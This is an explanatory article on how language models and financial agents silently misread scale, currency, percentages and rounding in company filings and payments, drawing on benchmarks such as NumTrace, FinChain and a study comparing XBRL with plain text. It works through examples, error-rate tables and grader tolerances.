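# Silent numerical, unit and currency errors by language models in financial tasks

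## What a financial number means, and how its meaning gets lost

A silent numerical error is a wrong number that triggers no exception, failed check or objection before someone relies on it. Language models can make such errors when they read company filings, compute ratios, keep books or send payments. Often the digits are correct, but the model has misinterpreted what they mean. It may have read thousands as millions, put a dollar sign on an amount in euros, or multiplied by 2.5 instead of 2.5%.

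Accountants have always had to guard against these mistakes. Language models create new ways to make them, because a model reads a number as text, along with whatever words are nearby, and its answer is just as fluent when the number is wrong. Many financial tasks now go to agents, which are language models that work in steps and use tools such as search, code or payment interfaces. An agent can pass a wrong number through several steps before a person sees it.

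### What stands around a figure

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that audits where the numbers in financial agents' answers come from, lists 4,955 as the correct value for Exxon Mobil's current debt, meaning debt due within a year. Exxon Mobil reports in millions of dollars, so the company owed $4.955 billion. The same digits could also mean $4,955 or 4,955 million yen. In countries that write decimals with a comma, they mean slightly less than five.

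A printed figure's scale is the multiplier that applies to it. Under the heading "in millions", 4,955 stands for 4,955,000,000. The unit is what the figure counts, such as dollars, shares, per cent or days, and it includes the currency. A figure also belongs to a period. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of three models that Zhu and colleagues tested, gave 7,832 as the current portion of Microsoft's long-term debt at the end of fiscal 2026. The correct figure was 9,227. The model had accurately copied 7,832, but from a first-quarter report. A figure also has a precision. If a company rounds to the nearest million and reports a debt of 4,955 million, it may owe anything between 4,954.5 and 4,955.5 million.

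Zhu and colleagues use "binding" to mean the link between a number and the entity, concept, period, unit and scope it refers to. Scope includes, for example, whether the number covers one firm or the whole group that the firm belongs to. GPT-6 Astra, another model in the test, reported that the investment group Point72 held 256 shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive. The group held 2,854,645 shares, and 256 was the number held by one of its firms.

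Little of this information appears next to the figure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Form, order, and terminology* (2010) lets companies state money amounts in whole dollars or in multiples of them. Companies that use multiples must say so directly beneath the statement's caption, at the top of the money columns, or at a suitable point in the narrative. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations has the same wording in August 2026. The international standard IFRS 18, reproduced by Better Regulation, requires companies to disclose their presentation currency and level of rounding prominently, and to repeat them where readers need it. A single header can also cover two scales. The model accounts in Grant Thornton's *IFRS Example Consolidated Financial Statements* are "expressed in thousands" of a fictional currency, "except per share amounts". Under that header, a profit of 1,200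 means 1.2 million, but earnings of 1.20 per share are not scaled.

Sometimes a document doesn't state the scale of its numbers. Large investment managers in the United States list their shareholdings every quarter on Form 13F. They gave the values in thousands of dollars until January 2023 and have used whole dollars since. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* explains that the filing date determines which convention applies, even when the report covers an older quarter. An entry of 150,000 therefore means $150 million in a report filed in December 2022, but $150,000 in an amendment to that report filed a month later. Even the SEC's page, which the agency last reviewed in March 2026, still describes the total as "in thousands" in one answer.

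### XBRL

XBRL is a reporting format that attaches the missing labels to each number. *XBRL Essentials*, published by XBRL International, which maintains the standard, calls a single piece of reported information a fact. For example, the fact that Acme Inc. made a profit of $10 million in 2013 joins a value to a concept (profit), an entity (Acme), a period (2013) and a unit (dollars). The concepts come from a published dictionary, called the taxonomy, so software can match one company's profit with another's. Since 2018 the SEC has phased in a version called Inline XBRL, which places the labels inside the readable page. Companies now prepare one document for both people and machines, according to the SEC's *Inline XBRL*. A browser ignores the labels and displays the page as usual. Other software extracts each labelled number and multiplies it by a power of ten that the label specifies, as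 XBRL International's *Inline XBRL Part 0* (2026) describes. For Exxon Mobil's 4,955 that power is six, so the software stores 4,955,000,000.

The people who fill in or check these labels also make mistakes. The SEC's *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019) describes a company that printed $800 million as the market value of its publicly held shares but entered $8 billion in the XBRL data. SEC staff were still finding such errors six years later. A notice relayed by XBRL US (2025) describes a company with $78 million on the page and $78 in the data. An agent also may not see the labels. The agents in the NumTrace test worked from plain text without them.

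### Percentages, minor units and rounding

A percentage is commonly written as either 34% or 0.34, and the numbers 34 and 0.34 differ by a factor of 100. XBRL allows only the decimal form, according to XBRL International's guidance note *Precision, Decimals and Units 1.0* (2008), which the organisation keeps online but does not currently endorse because parts of the standard have since changed. An automatic check from XBRL US looks for filers who enter 11 when they mean 11%, because software will read 11 as 1,100%.

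The difference between two percentages is measured in percentage points, or in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. If a profit margin rises from 10% to 12%, it has gained two percentage points, or 200 basis points, but it has grown by 20%. A reader who sees only that a 10% margin "rose 2%" cannot tell whether it is now 12% or 10.2%.

Payment systems often avoid decimals by counting in the minor unit, the smallest unit in which they record a currency or token. For the euro this is the cent, so €12.50 becomes 1,250. The yen has no smaller unit in use, so ¥1,250 stays 1,250. The same integer can therefore mean 12.50 or 1,250 of the main unit, depending on the currency code beside it.

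Rounding replaces a number with a nearby one that has fewer digits. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis tells companies to report amounts on its survey forms in thousands, so $1,455,328 becomes 1,455, and to leave out amounts below $500, which round to zero. Nobody can recover the $328 from the form. Rounding can also make correct totals look wrong. In an example from XBRL International's guidance note, a company reports earnings per share of 1.28 from continuing operations, .01 from discontinued operations and 1.30 in total. Each figure is correctly rounded, and XBRL International advises leaving them unchanged.

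A check that required exact agreement would reject those earnings figures. Most checks therefore have a tolerance, the largest difference from the reference value that they accept. With a tolerance of 1%, a check on 4,955 accepts anything from about 4,905 to 5,005. Choosing the tolerance is difficult. When Zhu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 for Exxon Mobil's current debt, it answered 4,892, which is the company's long-term debt due within one year and leaves out the rest of its short-term borrowing. The model had picked the wrong line of the accounts, but its answer was only 1.3% too low, so a check with a 2% tolerance would accept it, while one with a 1% tolerance would reject it.

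### One figure through five stages

An agent works on a financial task in five stages. It retrieves documents, extracts figures from them, calculates, reports a result and, if it has the authority, acts on it, for example by posting entries to a ledger or moving money. Zhu and colleagues built their test agents around the first four stages, under slightly different names.

Suppose a Dutch pump maker owes a patent owner 2.5% of its annual revenue. The company asks an agent to look up the revenue in its published accounts, work out the royalty and pay it. The accounts show revenue of 48,620 under the header "in thousands of euros", so the correct royalty is €1,215,500. The table shows how a single slip at each stage would affect the result if everything else were done correctly.

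| Stage | Correct output | What the agent loses | Royalty after the slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | The revenue row together with its header | The header, and with it the factor of 1,000 | €1,215.50 |
| Extract | 48,620,000 euros | The currency label: it stores dollars | $1,215,500 |
| Calculate | 48,620,000 × 0.025 = 1,215,500 | The percentage form: it multiplies by 2.5 | €121,550,000 |
| Report | €1,215,500 | The later digits: it writes "€1.2 million" and pays from that | €1,200,000 |
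| Act | 121,550,000 cents | The minor unit: it sends 1,215,500 to a system that counts in cents | €12,155 |

The loss at the first stage is the least obvious. Search systems usually cut long documents into short passages and give the model only those that match its query. If a cut separates the header from the revenue row, the model receives an accurate number without its scale. Zhu and colleagues guarded against this by keeping each table in one passage, but their agents still had to work out the scale of Form 13F holdings because the text gave those values without a unit. A missing header causes no visible error until the extraction stage, when the model has to write down an amount and guesses the scale. Zhu and colleagues label each error by the first stage at which it appears, and they warn that the cause may lie elsewhere.

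It is hard to tell from the final amount what went wrong. A payment of €12,155 could come from the minor-unit slip in the last row, or from a program that receives 0.025, treats it as a percentage and divides by 100 again. Two slips can also cancel out. An agent that multiplies by 2.5 instead of 0.025 and then does not convert to cents pays the correct sum, €1,215,500. If someone later fixes only one of the two slips, payments will start to be wrong.

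### What makes an error silent

Whether an error is silent depends on the surrounding system as well as the number. If the pump maker's bank refuses transfers above €5 million, the payment of €121,550,000 fails and somebody investigates, while the payment of €12,155 goes through.

Unlike a misread number, an invented one, often called a hallucination, appears in no source. It is also a silent error if it goes unnoticed, but searching the source document for it will usually expose it. The same search would not catch a misread number, such as the 256 shares of Take-Two Interactive, because its digits are in the document.

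An agent that refuses to give a figure because it cannot find one is less helpful than its user wanted, but it doesn't mislead them. A refusal can also be correct. US rules let a company omit a column from its executive pay tables when it has nothing to report there, and in that case Zhu and colleagues mark an agent correct if it answers that the company reported no such figure. They count refusals separately from wrong numbers, so a cautious agent doesn't look inaccurate.

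A crash is the most visible kind of failure. In the programming language Python, trying to convert the text "4,955" into a number stops the program with an error message, because the conversion does not accept commas. A programmer who sees this message will add a line that deletes commas. The program then runs without an error and returns 4955, with no record that the accounts were in millions.

People catch absurd numbers by comparing them with what they expect, so they would quickly notice a revenue of $4,955 for an oil company. For an obscure item, the reader has no firm expectation, and the wrong number may even look more natural than the right one. For example, a table of deferred executive pay at JPMorgan Chase listed an amount of $542 in plain dollars. Claude read the column as thousands and reported $0.54 million, which is a more plausible sum for a bank executive to defer.

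*XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* (Lugo, 2026) describes a study of 5,000 annual reports in which misread numbers outnumbered invented ones. Lugo suggests that a made-up number might stand out, while a wrong number from a real filing might not. The study did not test this journalist's remark, but the reasoning is sound for one common way of checking. A reviewer who goes back to the filing finds the digits in the expected row and has to look further, to a header or a filing date, to learn that the amount is wrong. Checking the arithmetic may not reveal the error either, because assets still equal liabilities plus equity if the model misreads a whole balance sheet by the same factor.

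## Misread scale and currency

When a model misreads a scale, it usually copies the digits correctly but misses the words that state the scale, which may be at the top of the table or on an earlier page. It then uses a scale that seems likely. Currency errors arise in much the same way, because a table with a hundred figures may name its currency only once, sometimes just with a "$" sign, which many countries use.

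### How a model comes to guess

Scale information can be lost or altered before the model reads a filing. Filings often arrive as PDFs or images, and a separate program, called a parser, converts them to text. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark for parsers, lists several faults that can occur when a parser turns a chart into a table. The parser may drop the chart's title and unit note. It may copy every number correctly but label the table "Values in USD thousands" when the chart is in millions. Or it may write 412.5 million as 412500000 without noting the change of scale. That amount is correct, but a model that has read "in millions" elsewhere in the document may multiply it by a million again.

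Search can also separate a figure from its label. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), which tests twenty models on company reports, describes this problem with cash flow figures. The table often runs over several pages, so a keyword search can return part of it but miss the header or a footnote on the previous page. The people who wrote the test's reference answers had the same difficulty.

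Even when the parser and the search both work, the model may overlook a scale or currency label. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with financial documents, reports that many failures occur after the system has found relevant evidence, because headers, captions and footnotes often determine what a number means.

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) measured this in small models. Ten open models, each able to run on a single consumer graphics card, answered 1,000 questions about recent filings by 45 large US companies. Each question came with three pages. The model had to return a value, its scale, the page number and a word-for-word quotation containing the value, or reply that the figure was not there. A program then checked that the quotation was on the page and that the value was in the quotation. The correct answers came from the companies' own XBRL labels.

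The ten models gave 944 wrong values that passed every check, and 57% of these were scale or unit errors. That is about 540 out of 10,000 answers, or one in 19. The checks could not catch these errors because the digits did appear in the quoted line.

Missing labels explain little of this result. For 30 questions, the page with the answer did not state units, but when Nandula excluded them, the share of scale and unit errors fell only to 54%. For the other questions, the page contained a scale word such as "millions" or gave the scale with the figure.

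The distance between number and label probably doesn't explain everything either. The models answered 79.2% of questions correctly on current figures from the main statements, and 50.5% on units and per-share amounts. They scored lower, at 41.4%, on numbers in running prose, where writers normally put "million" right beside the number. These scores count errors of every kind, so the prose questions may have been hard for other reasons.

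Nandula also let the models reason at length before they answered, and all five ranked models with such a mode then gave fewer wrong values that passed the checks. The count fell from 112 to 56 for gpt-oss-20b and from 110 to 61 for GLM-4.6V-Flash. The pages were the same as before, so the models must already have had the information they needed to avoid many of these errors. However, they generated 8 to 67 times as much text when they reasoned at length. Nandula did not count scale errors separately in this comparison, and sorted errors into types by fixed rules without the planned manual check. The models were also far smaller than frontier models, so the error rates may not apply to the systems that most firms would use.

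When a model misses the label, its answer often seems to follow what is usual for that kind of figure. Claude's reading of $542 in deferred pay as $0.54 million fits this pattern. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025) reports a similar error in school mathematics problems adapted to other cultures. In one problem, a pool 6 feet long, 4 feet wide and 5 feet deep costs $0.10 per cubic foot to fill. The volume is 120 cubic feet, so the cost is $12, and almost all the models got this right. When only the currency was changed, making the price 0.1 Haitian gourde, models calculated as if it were 1 gourde and answered 120. The paper attributes the error to patterns learned from the training data, which presumably contain many prices of ten cents and few of a tenth of a gourde. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may handle the gourde correctly.

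None of these studies traced what happens inside a model when it chooses a scale, so "guess" describes the answer, not a known internal process. If models do assume the usual scale, they will be right for most documents but wrong for unusual ones and for those written after the convention changes, as it did for Form 13F.

### Scale errors in 5,000 annual reports

*Can AI be trusted with financial data?*, the study of 5,000 annual reports that Lugo describes, measures scale errors separately from other mistakes. Marcelo Farr, William Johnson, Ariel Markelevich and Alexis Montecinos, who research accounting and finance, randomly sampled the reports from those published on the SEC's website between 2014 and 2023. They asked a language model with no special training for the task for 26 items, such as total assets and current income tax expense. Some of the items appear in the balance sheet, income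 statement or cash flow statement, and others only in the notes.

The team supplied the financial data as plain text, HTML and XBRL. HTML, the code behind web pages, marks where each row and cell of a table begins. Markelevich (2025) explains that the team could easily check the answers because the data were historical. In the table, the scale errors and the results for each part of the report come from Markelevich, and the overall rates come from Lugo. The rows for other errors and for the share of scale errors are calculated from these figures.

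| | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Scale errors | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |
| Other errors | 10.08% | 9.94% | 9.08% |
| Scale errors as a share of all errors | 45% | 37% | 1% |
| Errors on items in the main statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Errors on items in the notes | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |

The model got the scale wrong in about one answer in 12 with plain text and about one in 900 with XBRL. The overall error rate was 9.05 percentage points lower with XBRL than with plain text, and scale errors accounted for 8.05 of those points. Other errors hardly changed between formats. The smaller gap between plain text and HTML also came almost entirely from scale errors. HTML keeps the structure of a table, which may help a model connect a number to its header.

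The shares in the table are approximate because they combine scale rates that Markelevich published in July 2025 with overall rates that Lugo published in March 2026, and any revision of the study between those dates would affect them. Markelevich also writes that about half of the errors were scaling errors, which is close to the share for plain text but too high for HTML and far too high for XBRL.

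Markelevich told Lugo that the difference arises because XBRL amounts are in whole dollars, so the model does not have to find a header that gives the scale. XBRL therefore differs from the other formats in both labelling each number and writing it out in full. Writing numbers out in full might remove most scale errors even without labels. The study did not test this, which it could have done by giving the model ordinary text with every amount in whole dollars.

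When the model worked from text or HTML, its error rate was much higher for items in the notes than for items in the main statements. With XBRL, its error rate for notes was slightly lower than for the main statements, and three quarters lower than with plain text. Notes can run to dozens of pages, and many of their tables have their own headers, so scale errors may have been especially common there. Markelevich does not break down scale errors by part of the report. The overall error rates are close to those for the main statements, which suggests that only about a tenth of the answers concerned notes.

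The model made more mistakes with larger companies, and with companies that had more business or geographic segments or more complex financial accounts. Markelevich pointed out to Lugo that users are most likely to be interested in the larger companies. A company with many segments also reports many similar figures, which gives a model more chances to choose the wrong one. Neither account shows whether scale errors increase with company size.

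The team repeated the analysis with a newer version of Google's Gemini, and the newer version made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML. A firm therefore can't assume that an upgrade will reduce these errors, and should test a new model on its own documents first. The team did the rerun by March 2026, so it doesn't show how models from late 2026 would perform.

With XBRL, the model still answered about one question in eleven incorrectly. When it had the filing's data, it invented figures in under 2% of answers. The other main errors in the study were using the wrong figure from the same filing and confusing line items. A label helps only if the model picks the right line, which Claude failed to do with Exxon Mobil's debt. XBRL data also includes companies' own mistakes, such as when one filer entered $78 instead of $78 million.

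A more recent test showed no difference in accuracy. XBRL US's *AI Needs Structure, and Structure Needs AI* (2026) describes how the organisation asked Claude to compare the gross and operating margins of the four largest grocery chains over three years, first from XBRL data and then from ordinary documents. Claude arrived at identical numbers both times, but used 11,801 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with the XBRL data and 20,912 with the ordinary documents. The software stopped reading the ordinary documents after 100,000 characters, and after further attempts Claude switched to the companies' earnings releases, which are shorter but unaudited.

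XBRL US promotes the format, so its finding that XBRL made the numbers no more accurate went against its own interests. But the test was small and used prominent figures from well-known companies. A margin is also a poor test of scale, because a gross profit of 30 on revenue of 120 gives 25% whether the accounts are in thousands or millions. XBRL US also compared the underlying numbers, however, and they matched.

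*FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) tested agents on 500 questions that each required a specific financial figure. Claude Opus answered 90.8% correctly when it could query a structured database and 19.8% when it had only web search. This gap is much wider than the one between XBRL and HTML, but it is harder to interpret because it covers errors of every kind. An agent with only web search also has to find the right document before it can misread the scale.

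### Four kinds of currency error

A model can misread a currency as well as a scale, but it can also identify both currencies correctly and make a mistake converting between them. The examples below use round exchange rates to keep the arithmetic simple.

Language models sometimes add amounts in different currencies without converting them. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) observed this error at Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*. Every month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index. In one of their examples, a model adds a company's debt in dollars to its market value in euros. If the debt is $6 billion, the shares are worth €10 billion and a euro costs $1.20, then the debt is worth €5 billion and the correct total is €15 billion. A model that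 adds the printed figures gets 16 billion, 6.7% too high. If it divides debt by market value without converting, it gets 0.60 instead of 0.50. A ratio has no currency sign, so the answer doesn't show that the model mixed two currencies.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk trace many such mixtures to the search for data, where models misread the layout of tables on web pages or combined new figures with those from an earlier query. A similar problem can arise within a single currency. London share prices usually appear in pence, while a company may report its earnings in pounds. A share price of 450 pence and earnings of £0.30 per share give a price-earnings ratio of 15, but a model that divides 450 by 0.30 gets 1,500.

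**A model can leave out the exchange rate or invert it.** Suppose a customer in the United States owes $1,200,000 to a company that keeps its books in euros. At $1.20 per euro, the company should record €1,000,000. A model that leaves out the conversion records €1,200,000, and one that multiplies by 1.20 instead of dividing records €1,440,000. The price error at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, also involved a missing conversion.

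Inverting an exchange rate causes a larger error than omitting it. If one euro costs *r* dollars, an amount of *A* dollars is worth *A*/*r* euros. Omitting the rate gives *A*, which is wrong by a factor of *r*, while multiplying by the rate gives *A* × *r*, which is wrong by a factor of *r*². At a rate of 1.20, the errors are 20% and 44%. At 150 yen to the dollar, a payment of ¥150 million is worth $1 million, but a model that omits the rate gets $150 million, and one that inverts it gets $22.5 billion.

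Somebody will probably question a payment of $22.5 billion, so the errors most likely to go unnoticed are those in converting between currencies of similar value. If a euro costs 0.95 Swiss francs, a bill for 1,000,000 francs comes to about €1,053,000. Omitting the rate gives €1,000,000 and inverting it gives €950,000, both of which look plausible.

Models can easily invert exchange rates because market conventions differ between currencies. Traders normally quote the euro in dollars per euro, but the yen in yen per dollar. A rate of 1.20 with no description is as ambiguous as 4,955 without its header, because the model has to infer which currency is priced in the other.

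**Using a rate from the wrong date.** A Spanish group owns a company in the United States that earned revenue of $60 million during the year and held $12.5 million in cash at year-end. The average rate for the year was $1.20 per euro, and the closing rate, on the last day, was $1.25. Accounting rules require the group to convert the cash at the closing rate and the revenue at the rates on the days of the sales, which companies commonly approximate with the year's average. The group should therefore report revenue of €50 million and cash of €10 million. A model that applies the closing rate to both amounts reports revenue of €48 million, which is 4% too low. If it uses the average rate for both, revenue is right but cash comes to €10.4 million, about 4% too high.

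This mistake is particularly hard to notice because both rates are real and both answers are plausible. A model without access to market data can only use a rate that its user supplies or one from its training data, which may be years old.

A reviewer also can't check a converted amount by searching for its digits in the source. Neither the €48 million nor the correct €50 million appears in the American company's accounts, so the reviewer has to find the original amount, choose the exchange rate and repeat the calculation.

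**Models can confuse currencies that share a sign.** Suppose a Canadian retailer reports revenue of "$50 million" in Canadian dollars and a US competitor reports "$40 million". If a Canadian dollar is worth 72 US cents, the Canadian company's revenue is US$36 million. A model that treats both figures as US dollars overstates that revenue by 39% and wrongly ranks the Canadian company as the larger one. The Mexican peso also uses "$". At 18 pesos to the US dollar, 50 million pesos is worth only US$2.8 million. Similarly, "¥" can mean Japanese yen or Chinese yuan, and "kr" can mean Swedish, Norwegian or Danish currency.

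Three-letter codes such as USD, CAD and MXN remove the ambiguity of the "$" sign. XBRL uses these codes for its currency units, and typed amounts, which store a value with its currency and scale, can use them too. A code on each amount does not specify the direction of an exchange rate or the date it applies to.

### Evidence on currency errors

Researchers rarely measure currency errors separately. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk list mixing currencies as one of 22 types of error, but they deliberately give no rates because the results depend heavily on the model, the wording of the prompt and chance. They noticed fewer reasoning failures as newer versions of the models appeared during their ten months of testing, but models were still misinterpreting financial figures in January 2026.

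The studies that count scale errors provide little evidence on currency errors. Farr and colleagues worked with annual reports filed in the United States, nearly all of which are in US dollars, so their model had few opportunities to confuse currencies. Nandula also used filings from US companies and reported scale and unit errors as one category. *Lost in Cultural Translation* covers many currencies, but it uses short mathematics problems instead of company accounts and describes the tenfold error with the gourde only as an example. None of these studies reports how often models omit exchange rates, invert them, use rates from the wrong date or misread the "$" sign.

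In 2021, Fengbin Zhu and colleagues published TAT-QA, a benchmark with questions about tables and text from company reports. Each answer has a separate field for the scale, such as thousand, million or per cent, and the scoring program reports how often a model fills it in correctly. The answers have no such field for currency.

A benchmark for currency errors would need filings in several currencies and some questions that require a conversion. Its reference answers would have to specify the exchange rate, its direction and its date. Otherwise, if a model's answer differed from the reference by 4%, a grader could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or used another defensible rate.

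## Percentages, rounding and decimal precision

A model can identify the scale and currency correctly and still mishandle the number. It may put a percentage into a formula in the wrong form, round a value before a later step uses it, or give more or fewer digits than the problem allows. These errors range from well under 1% to a factor of 100. The small ones are hard to grade because careful people also round.

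### Percentages, percentage points and basis points

Suppose a company pays 5% interest a year on a loan of $1 million, and the bank raises the rate. The cost depends on how the bank expresses the increase.

| The rate rises by | New rate | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of the old rate | 5.75% | $57,500 |
| 15 percentage points | 20% | $200,000 |
| 15 basis points | 5.15% | $51,500 |

If a change in an interest rate is recorded only as 0.15, it could mean a relative increase of 15%, an increase of 15 percentage points, or an increase of 15 basis points (0.15 percentage points). For a $1 million loan at 5%, these readings would raise the interest from $50,000 to $57,500, $200,000 or $51,500, respectively. Someone would probably question the $200,000 bill, but the other two amounts both look reasonable.

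The same rate may appear as 5.15% in a report, 515 basis points in a trader's speech, and 0.0515 in a program's input, so agents often have to convert between these forms. Converting to basis points means multiplying a percentage by 100 or a decimal by 10,000. A model that uses the wrong one of these factors gets a result 100 times too large or too small.

*FinMTM* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 image-reading models on questions about financial charts and reports. The team reviewed 1,133 responses from Gemini 3 Pro by hand. In the calculation questions with low scores, the model had usually planned the steps sensibly but started from a wrong number, for example by reading the wrong line on a chart. It then made the result worse by converting inconsistently between percentages and basis points. The team does not report how often these conversion errors occurred.

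### Rounding in the middle of a calculation

If $100,000 earns 7% a year, compounded monthly, it grows to $100,000 × (1 + 0.07/12)³⁶⁰ after 30 years. The monthly rate, one twelfth of 7%, is 0.58333...%, with the 3 repeating forever, so anyone who writes it as a decimal has to round or truncate it.

| Monthly rate used | Final amount | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07/12, unrounded | $811,650 | none |
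| 0.583% | $810,682 | −0.12% |
| 0.58% | $802,024 | −1.2% |
| 0.6% | $861,535 | +6.1% |

Rounding the monthly rate to 0.58% makes each month's growth factor about 0.0033% too small. The error is negligible for one month, but it compounds over 360 months and leaves the account more than $9,600 short.

A pocket calculator avoids most of the loss from rounding intermediate results because it keeps digits that it does not display. A language model working in text usually continues from the figure it has just written, so if it rounds a result to 0.58%, it loses the remaining digits, which a program doing the whole calculation would keep.

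Rounding can do even more damage when a calculation subtracts two similar numbers. If a profit margin falls eight basis points, from 10.34% to 10.26%, a model that first rounds both margins to 10.3% will report no change. Rounding to a fixed number of decimal places can also distort small numbers. At 150 yen to the dollar, one yen is worth about $0.00667, but a model that keeps two decimal places will use $0.01 and value ¥150 million at $1.5 million instead of $1 million.

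In *XFINBENCH*, Zhang, Cao and Liao (2025) identified rounding during a calculation and using a wrong or incomplete formula as the two main causes of wrong answers. They tested 18 models on problems from graduate finance textbooks and reviewed 400 randomly chosen answers that o1, an older OpenAI model, gave to calculation problems.

In 55.2% of the answers, o1 reasoned correctly and made no rounding or formula errors. The other 44.8% is an upper limit on the share with rounding errors, because it also includes answers with the wrong formula. Wrong formulas were more common in answers with faulty reasoning, while rounding errors often appeared in answers that were otherwise well reasoned. A reviewer who checks only whether the method makes sense would tend to miss the rounding errors.

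In one problem, o1 was asked to value an American option, which gives its owner the right to trade an asset at a fixed price at any time until a set date. The usual method builds a tree of possible future prices and works backwards from the last date, so each value depends on later ones. In one answer, o1 rounded while building the tree and ignored the owner's right to trade early.

### Unwanted rounding and unsupported digits

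A model can get a total wrong by rounding a quantity that should stay fractional. *FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a rebate of $2.03 per credit applies to 175.5 credits, for a correct total of about $356.27. GPT-5-mini counted only whole credits, multiplied 175 by 2.03 and answered $355.25. The multiplication was correct, and dropping the half would have been right for something sold only in whole units, such as concert tickets, but nothing in this problem justified it.

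The difference is only about one dollar, but a system that always rounds down makes errors in the same direction, so the errors add up. If it dropped half a credit from each of 100,000 rebates, it would underpay customers by $101,500.

A model can also give more digits than its source supports. Suppose a press release reports revenue of $1.2 billion and a profit margin of exactly 12%. The profit is about $144 million, but writing it as $144,000,000.00 implies that it is known to the cent. Revenue reported as $1.2 billion could be anything from $1.15 billion to $1.25 billion, so the profit could be anything from $138 million to $150 million.

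In FinMTM, Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro sometimes gave precise values from charts with no axis scale or data labels, so nobody could check the values against the chart. The benchmark's own answers can also be unclear about precision, leaving a reader unable to tell whether a final zero was measured. For example, the expected answer to one sample question about the gap between two lines on a chart is 60.0, but a later question in the same conversation describes that gap as "about 60.0".

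### What the error counts show

Xie and colleagues counted these mistakes in six models' answers to the same 200 FinChain questions, assigning each answer to one category. FinChain generates its questions and reference answers from short programs, so the models do not have to look anything up in a filing. "Unit or precision" includes confusing a percentage with a decimal, or dollars with millions. "Computational" means the formula was suitable but the arithmetic was wrong. The last column is calculated from the team's counts.

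| Model | Unit or precision errors | Computational errors | All errors | Unit or precision as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1.5% | 7.5% | 19.5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 1.5% | 18.0% | 29.5% | 5% |
| Finance-Qwen | 2.0% | 24.5% | 90.0% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 2.0% | 44.0% | 66.0% | 3% |
| Fin-R1 | 4.5% | 35.5% | 61.0% | 7% |
| Mathstral | 6.0% | 36.0% | 76.5% | 8% |

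The rates for unit and precision errors are based on few answers; 1.5% is three out of 200. Four of the six models had rates of 2% or less, compared with about 5% for scale and unit errors in Nandula's test, but Fin-R1 came close to that rate and Mathstral exceeded it. The lower rates may be partly because FinChain states every input in the question, whereas the models in Nandula's test had to find the scale on a page. Some unit and precision errors may also be missing from the counts, because each answer gets only one label, even if it has both a wrong formula and a wrong unit.

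The line between the two categories is not always clear. In one example, GPT-5-mini multiplied 3,592,610.3 by 1.8632 and got $6,693,751.51, which is correct to the cent. Xie and colleagues list this answer as a computational error, saying that the multiplication is wrong and the total should be about $6.68 million. A factor of 1.86 would give $6.68 million, so the disagreement may be about rounding, or about an earlier step that produced the factor.

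Experts who checked FinChain's programs, which had been drafted with help from a language model, found similar problems. They marked 29 of the 290 programs as faulty. The most common fault, found in 12 of them, was wrong or inconsistent handling of numbers, units or rounding. The team corrected the programs before running its tests.

Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, examined 80 wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, an open model released in early 2025, to see whether calculation errors depend on how hard a problem is. They counted large losses of precision through rounding as calculation errors. Calculation errors caused 9 of 20 failures on easy problems (45%), 8 of 20 on medium ones (40%) and 15 of 40 on hard ones (37.5%).

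These are shares of wrong answers, and the model failed more often on hard problems. Multiplying each share by the model's failure rate at that level suggests that calculation errors made about 4.9% of its answers to easy problems wrong, 4.1% to medium ones and 5.5% to hard ones. Its arithmetic was therefore not much safer on easy problems than on hard ones, and with samples this small, the differences mean little. Using the wrong formula, by contrast, caused one of 20 failures on easy problems but 14 of 40 on hard ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that better handling of unit conversions, percentage forms, significant digits and signs would improve accuracy most on easy and medium problems.

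*BizFinBench.v2* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from customers of a financial platform. In one task, a model calculates financial indicators from complex data, sometimes with irrelevant formulas in the prompt. The team tested each model twice, once asking only for the final answer and once asking for step-by-step reasoning.

| | Final answer only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.2% | 86.7% |
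| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.8% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.7% | 54.2% |
| Grok-4 | 9.3% | 20.5% |

Two financial experts answered every question in this task correctly. Six other experts sorted wrong answers from the whole benchmark, 500 from each of several models, into five types. One type is "high-precision computational distortion", in which the model could not reliably carry out complex calculations to the standard that finance requires. Grok-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher proportion of these errors than other models. The category includes faulty methods as well as wrong digits, so it does not measure rounding alone.

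The scores also depend heavily on the instructions. DeepSeek-R1 more than doubled its score when it had to reason step by step, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost two thirds of its score. A low figure in this table is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do arithmetic. All the models in these counts date from 2025 or earlier.

### How graders treat small differences

A grading program usually accepts an answer if its relative error, |answer − reference| / |reference|, is no more than a tolerance ε. Tang and colleagues set ε at 0.2%, and Zhang and colleagues set it at 0.5% in XFinBench. BizBench, an older benchmark, allows 1%, and FinChain allows 5%. The table applies these four tolerances to several wrong or rounded answers, including the figure for Exxon Mobil's current debt that Claude took from the wrong line of the accounts.

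| Answer | Reference | Difference | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings at a monthly rate of 0.583%: $810,682 | $811,650 | 0.12% | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Rebate on whole credits: $355.25 | $356.27 | 0.28% | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| Savings at a monthly rate of 0.58%: $802,024 | $811,650 | 1.2% | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| Exxon Mobil's debt: 4,892 | 4,955 | 1.3% | reject | reject | reject | accept |
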